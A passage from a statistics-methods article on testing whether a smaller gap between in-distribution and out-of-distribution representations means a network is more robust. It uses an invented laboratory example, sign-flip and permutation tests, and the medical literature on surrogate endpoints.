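The noise is a positive control, and the gap rises with the damage, as it should. If the gap had stayed flat, a later finding of "no difference" would have meant little. The tint is a harmless shift, but it produces a larger gap than medium noise, which lowers accuracy by eight points. Align could therefore shrink the gap by removing differences that never affected accuracy.

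### Power

With six pairs, the sign-flip test rejects at the 0.05 level only if all six differences have the same sign. If the true gain is $\mu$ and the differences are normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the power is approximately $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)^6$.

The differences in accuracy across the four pilot pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Four pairs give only a rough estimate, so the laboratory plans with an 80% upper confidence bound of 1.04 points. The power is then about 85% for detecting a two-point gain but only 33% for a one-point gain. It will be lower if results vary more on the held-out shifts than on the development shifts used in the pilot.

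*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives similar guidance for reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error. Leutenegger also planned to calculate the smallest detectable effect from a pilot. Because of a coding error, Leutenegger first calculated it from the variation in the main results, so the standard would have depended on the data it was meant to judge. Leutenegger corrected the error and reported both values.

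### A smaller gap without better accuracy

The laboratory now trains its six pairs of networks and starts using the held-out set, which has 2,000 labelled photographs for each shift. All the networks have an ID accuracy of about 94%, so the methods can be compared without adjusting for differences in ID accuracy.

Running two tests raises the chance of a false positive. Holm's correction would require one p-value of 0.025 or less, which six pairs can't produce. The laboratory therefore decided in advance to test the gap first, and to test accuracy only if the gap result is significant. Each test can then use the full 0.05 level, because a false claim requires a false positive in the gap test if Align doesn't change the gap, and in the accuracy test if it does.

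The laboratory used other networks and shifts to choose among the 12 combinations of layer and distance, so the choice needs no correction here. If it had tried all 12 on the final runs, it would have needed to find the largest standardised difference among them for every sign pattern, as in a search over layers.

| Pair (invented) | Gap, ordinary | Gap, Align | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Align | Change in accuracy |
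|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.079 | 70.8% | 71.7% | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.082 | 71.9% | 71.3% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.080 | 71.1% | 71.5% | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 72.4% | 71.3% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.077 | 70.6% | 71.4% | +0.8 |
| 6 | 0.114 | 0.077 | 71.6% | 71.8% | +0.2 |
| Mean | 0.120 | 0.080 | 71.4% | 71.5% | +0.1 |

The gap shrinks in all six pairs (p = 0.031). Accuracy rises in four pairs and falls in two (p = 0.81).

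*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect and its interval before the p-value, and using intervals based on the t distribution rather than bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than about eight runs. Following this advice, the laboratory reports that Align reduced the gap by 0.040, or a third, with a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.047. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 0.9. This interval excludes a gain of two points, so the laboratory can say that Align has no worthwhile benefit on average over these three shifts.

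The averages also hide differences between the shifts:

| Held-out shift (invented) | Gap, ordinary → Align | Accuracy, ordinary → Align |
|---|---|---|
| New region | 0.060 → 0.045 | 80.1% → 81.5% |
| New make of camera | 0.070 → 0.055 | 75.8% → 76.2% |
| Infrared | 0.230 → 0.140 | 58.3% → 56.8% |

The gap shrinks most on infrared photographs, where accuracy falls. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* that average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on the worst shift a network might face. They propose a score that adds the worst error to $1/(N-2)$ times the difference between the worst and best errors, where $N$ is the number of shifts. With three shifts the multiplier is 1, so the score is 41.7 + 21.8 = 63.5 for ordinary training and 43.2 + 24.7 = 67.9 for Align. Lower is better, so Align does worse on this measure.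 The laboratory had chosen average accuracy as its measure beforehand, so it reports this result as exploratory.

To find out why accuracy fell, the laboratory can use a method from *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021). The laboratory keeps each network's representations fixed, trains new linear classifiers on them using half the labelled photographs, and tests the classifiers on the other half.

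| Error rate (invented) | Ordinary | Align |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, ID photographs | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| New classifier trained on infrared only, tested on infrared | 28.0% | 35.0% |
| New classifier trained on both sources, tested on infrared | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Original classifier, infrared photographs | 41.7% | 43.2% |

Align made the original classifier a better fit for infrared photographs. It is 8.2 points worse on them than a classifier trained for them, compared with 13.7 points under ordinary training. But Align also made the animals harder to tell apart. Even a classifier trained on infrared photographs gets 35% wrong, up from 28% under ordinary training. The representations of the two sources became more alike partly because they lost information about the classes.

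Galstyan and colleagues found something similar in real networks trained on tissue slides from several hospitals. How easily a linear classifier could tell the hospitals apart did not correlate with the error on a new hospital. As training made the hospitals harder to distinguish, the classes in slides from new hospitals often became harder to separate too. The hospitals remained easy to distinguish in a frozen network pretrained on ordinary photographs, yet its error on the test hospital was about 7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks differed in architecture and pretraining, so invariance to hospital may not explain the difference in error, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

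Invariance did help in one of their experiments, on coloured digits. Most methods made the training sources indistinguishable but not the new ones, and their errors on the new sources were usually above 80%. One method, at the right strength, made all the sources indistinguishable, and its error fell to 9%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included in their comparison three methods that directly shrink a distance between the representations of different training sources. Their average accuracies were 67.2%, 66.8% and 66.4%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in all. But they didn't report the distances, so the methods may have failed to shrink the gap on new sources.

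### The strongest conclusion from each test

| Claim | Test | Unit of replication | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ID and OOD representations differ | Permutation test, using the maximum over any layers searched | Input, or group of related inputs | This network represents these two sources differently |
| 2. The gap is negligible | Equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance | Input or group for one network; run for a training method | The gap is below the margin on this shift |
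| 3. The gap is smaller in A than in B | Sign-flip test on paired runs, or permutation test on unpaired runs | Run | Method A gives smaller gaps than B on these shifts |
| 4. The gap predicts OOD accuracy | Permutation of accuracies among runs, adjusting for ID accuracy | Run, training method or shift, depending on the claim | Networks with smaller gaps tend to be more accurate on these shifts |

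None of these conclusions shows that shrinking the gap makes a network more robust. Showing that requires an experiment that changes the gap and measures accuracy, and the result applies only to the method used to change the gap. In the invented example, the laboratory has established claim 3 for Align and found no useful gain in accuracy.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that measures survival can take many years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. They then need evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival.

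In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for this. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* states them as four conditions:

- The treatment significantly improves the final outcome.
- The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are significantly correlated.
- The treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

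Align (the treatment) shrinks the gap (the surrogate) but doesn't raise OOD accuracy (the outcome). Within each method, networks with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between gap and accuracy is −0.60 among the six ordinary networks and −0.74 among the six Align networks. Neither correlation is significant with so few runs, but even if both were real, it would be misleading to infer from them that shrinking the gap raises accuracy.

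A small trial can satisfy the last of Prentice's conditions just because it lacks statistical power. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In the wildlife networks, for example, a favorable random seed could produce both a small gap and high accuracy.

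Researchers now often compare many trials instead. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. The *trial-level correlation* measures how well one effect predicts the other across trials. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes the standard used by IQWiG, the German health-assessment institute. IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this correlation is at least 0.85. If the lower end is 0.7 or less, it does not accept the surrogate as valid.

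For an ID–OOD gap, each point would show a training method's effects on the gap and on accuracy, relative to ordinary training. A correlation of 0.95 would meet the German standard with 15 independent methods, while a correlation of 0.90 would need 86. The methods should also be comparable. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) constructs two groups of product changes. The surrogate has no predictive value within either group, but pooling them gives a squared correlation of 0.81. Pooling methods that add noise to training images with methods that align representations could mislead in the same way.

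Measurement noise has the opposite effect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, noise in both measured effects reduces the squared correlation from its true value of 0.6 to 0.24. Researchers can correct for this if they know how precise each estimate is. A correlation can also be weak for other reasons. Schultzberg analysed 183 experiments with news headlines, using a language model to rate how informative each headline was. The ratings and click rates were both fairly precise, but the squared correlation between the effects on them was only 0.023 even after correction. The ratings measured clarity rather than appeal, so a weak relationship is not very surprising.

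Weir and Taylor rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels. The weakest is biological plausibility, the next is a correlation across patients, and the strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. By this standard, the domain-adaptation bound provides the weakest level of evidence and a correlation across networks provides the middle level. The strongest level would require experiments with many training methods.

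Drug regulators have often accepted surrogates on weaker evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US authorisations of cancer drugs based on surrogates, of which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality. In another review, of 185 trials, estimated treatment effects were 28–48% larger on average in trials that used surrogates than in those that measured final outcomes.

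The analogy with medicine is imperfect, mainly because the real outcome is much easier to measure in machine learning. Measuring ten-year survival takes ten years, but the laboratory could label 400 infrared photographs this week. A gap is worth validating only where even a few hundred labels are hard to get, or where someone must compare far more networks or datasets than they can label data for.

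Training can also target the surrogate itself. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a common approach, which is to minimise

$$\text{ID error} + \alpha \times \text{distance between the ID and OOD representations},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on the distance. Drug companies also design drugs to change a surrogate, but here an optimiser works directly on the number being reported, and it can lower that number by discarding useful information. A gap that predicted accuracy across ordinary networks may stop doing so once training tries to shrink it.

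Another difference is that blood pressure has the same units in every patient, whereas the scale of a gap depends on the network unless the researcher removes it. Trials also recruit patients from a population that doctors can describe, but researchers have no list of future shifts to sample from. One advantage of machine learning is that a laboratory can train with the same seed under both methods, while a patient usually can't receive both treatments from the same starting point.

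### Objections

Testing a claim about a training method requires some retraining, which takes a lot of compute, but a good choice of comparison can reduce the amount needed. Chen and colleagues compared a language model before and after fine-tuning, and used reruns of the fine-tuning to judge whether the change was unusually large. They prove that $k$ reruns can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$ in such a test, however large the change. The lowest possible p-value with four reruns is therefore 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns.

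Comparing two training recipes directly takes much less compute. Chen and colleagues did four runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and four of a method that trains on preferences between answers. Every supervised run changed the model more than every preference run did. If the recipes had the same effect, a complete separation like this, in either direction, would occur at most 2.9% of the time.

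Researchers can also limit retraining to the stage that the claim is about, such as fine-tuning, or use copies that others have trained. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) accompanies a public set of BERT models trained from different seeds and proposes a bootstrap that resamples both the seeds and the test examples. If none of these options is feasible, researchers can still test a claim about the network they have.

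**If only one large model exists**, repeating the study on several smaller models is useful, but the result may not carry over to the large one. Claims based on the large model should be limited to that particular model, and the minimum procedure below can support them.

**The shifts tested are not those met in use.** This is the strongest objection, and no procedure can fully answer it. Suppose Align had improved accuracy on all three held-out shifts, and that those were a random sample of the shifts it will meet. The 95% lower bound on the share of shifts on which it helps would still be only 37%. With ten successes out of ten, the bound would be 74%. Real test shifts are rarely a random sample, so even these bounds are optimistic.

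Monitoring after deployment can provide some of the missing evidence. Schultzberg warns that a company may stop measuring the real outcome in cases where it trusts the surrogate. If the relationship between the two then breaks down, the remaining data may look normal. The remedy is to measure the outcome for a random sample of those cases. For the wildlife cameras, this means labelling some photographs from places where the gap is small as well as where it is large.

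**Fixed procedures may stifle exploration.** *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that if registering a plan in advance makes a paper easier to publish, supervisors may push students towards safe tests of existing ideas. However, *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that exploratory work needs no registered plan and can supply hypotheses for later tests. *Position* (2024) argues that most empirical work in machine learning is exploratory, but that authors present it as confirmatory.

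The nine steps apply when a researcher wants to claim that a network or method is more robust. Before that, the researcher can try any number of layers and distances, as the laboratory did with its pilot networks. The plan can also change. Leutenegger made three changes before fitting the main data and four decisions after seeing some of it, listed them all, and reported that 24 of 88 predictions had failed. The plan was not publicly registered, and some of the main results were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a blind test. But readers can see which choices were made after seeing data, which is impossible with most papers.

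### A minimum version for one model

A researcher with a single trained network can do the following, usually without any retraining:

1. Name the network and the OOD source, and choose one layer and distance in advance.
2. Measure the distance between two groups of held-out ID inputs, then between ID and OOD inputs.
3. Run a permutation test that keeps related inputs together.
4. Repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the network, on corruptions of increasing strength, and on a change known to be harmless.
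5. Label about 400 randomly chosen OOD inputs and measure accuracy.
6. Report the gap, the accuracy and their intervals, and restrict the wording to "this network on this source".

Suppose the laboratory had only the Align network from pair 1, and the network's results on the new region matched the average for its method. The gap is 0.045. If none of 1,000 shuffles gives a gap as large, the p-value is 1/1,001. Accuracy on the new region, estimated from 400 labels, is 81.5%, give or take 3.8 points, compared with 94% on ID photographs. The laboratory can conclude that the network represents the new region differently and is roughly 12 points less accurate there. The permutation test adds little, because the laboratory can already judge robustness from the measured accuracy.

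A researcher who tests only one network can't tell whether Align made the gap small, whether another run would give the same result, or whether networks with smaller gaps are more accurate. If the researcher skips the labels to save money, the network's robustness on the new region also remains unknown, however small the gap.
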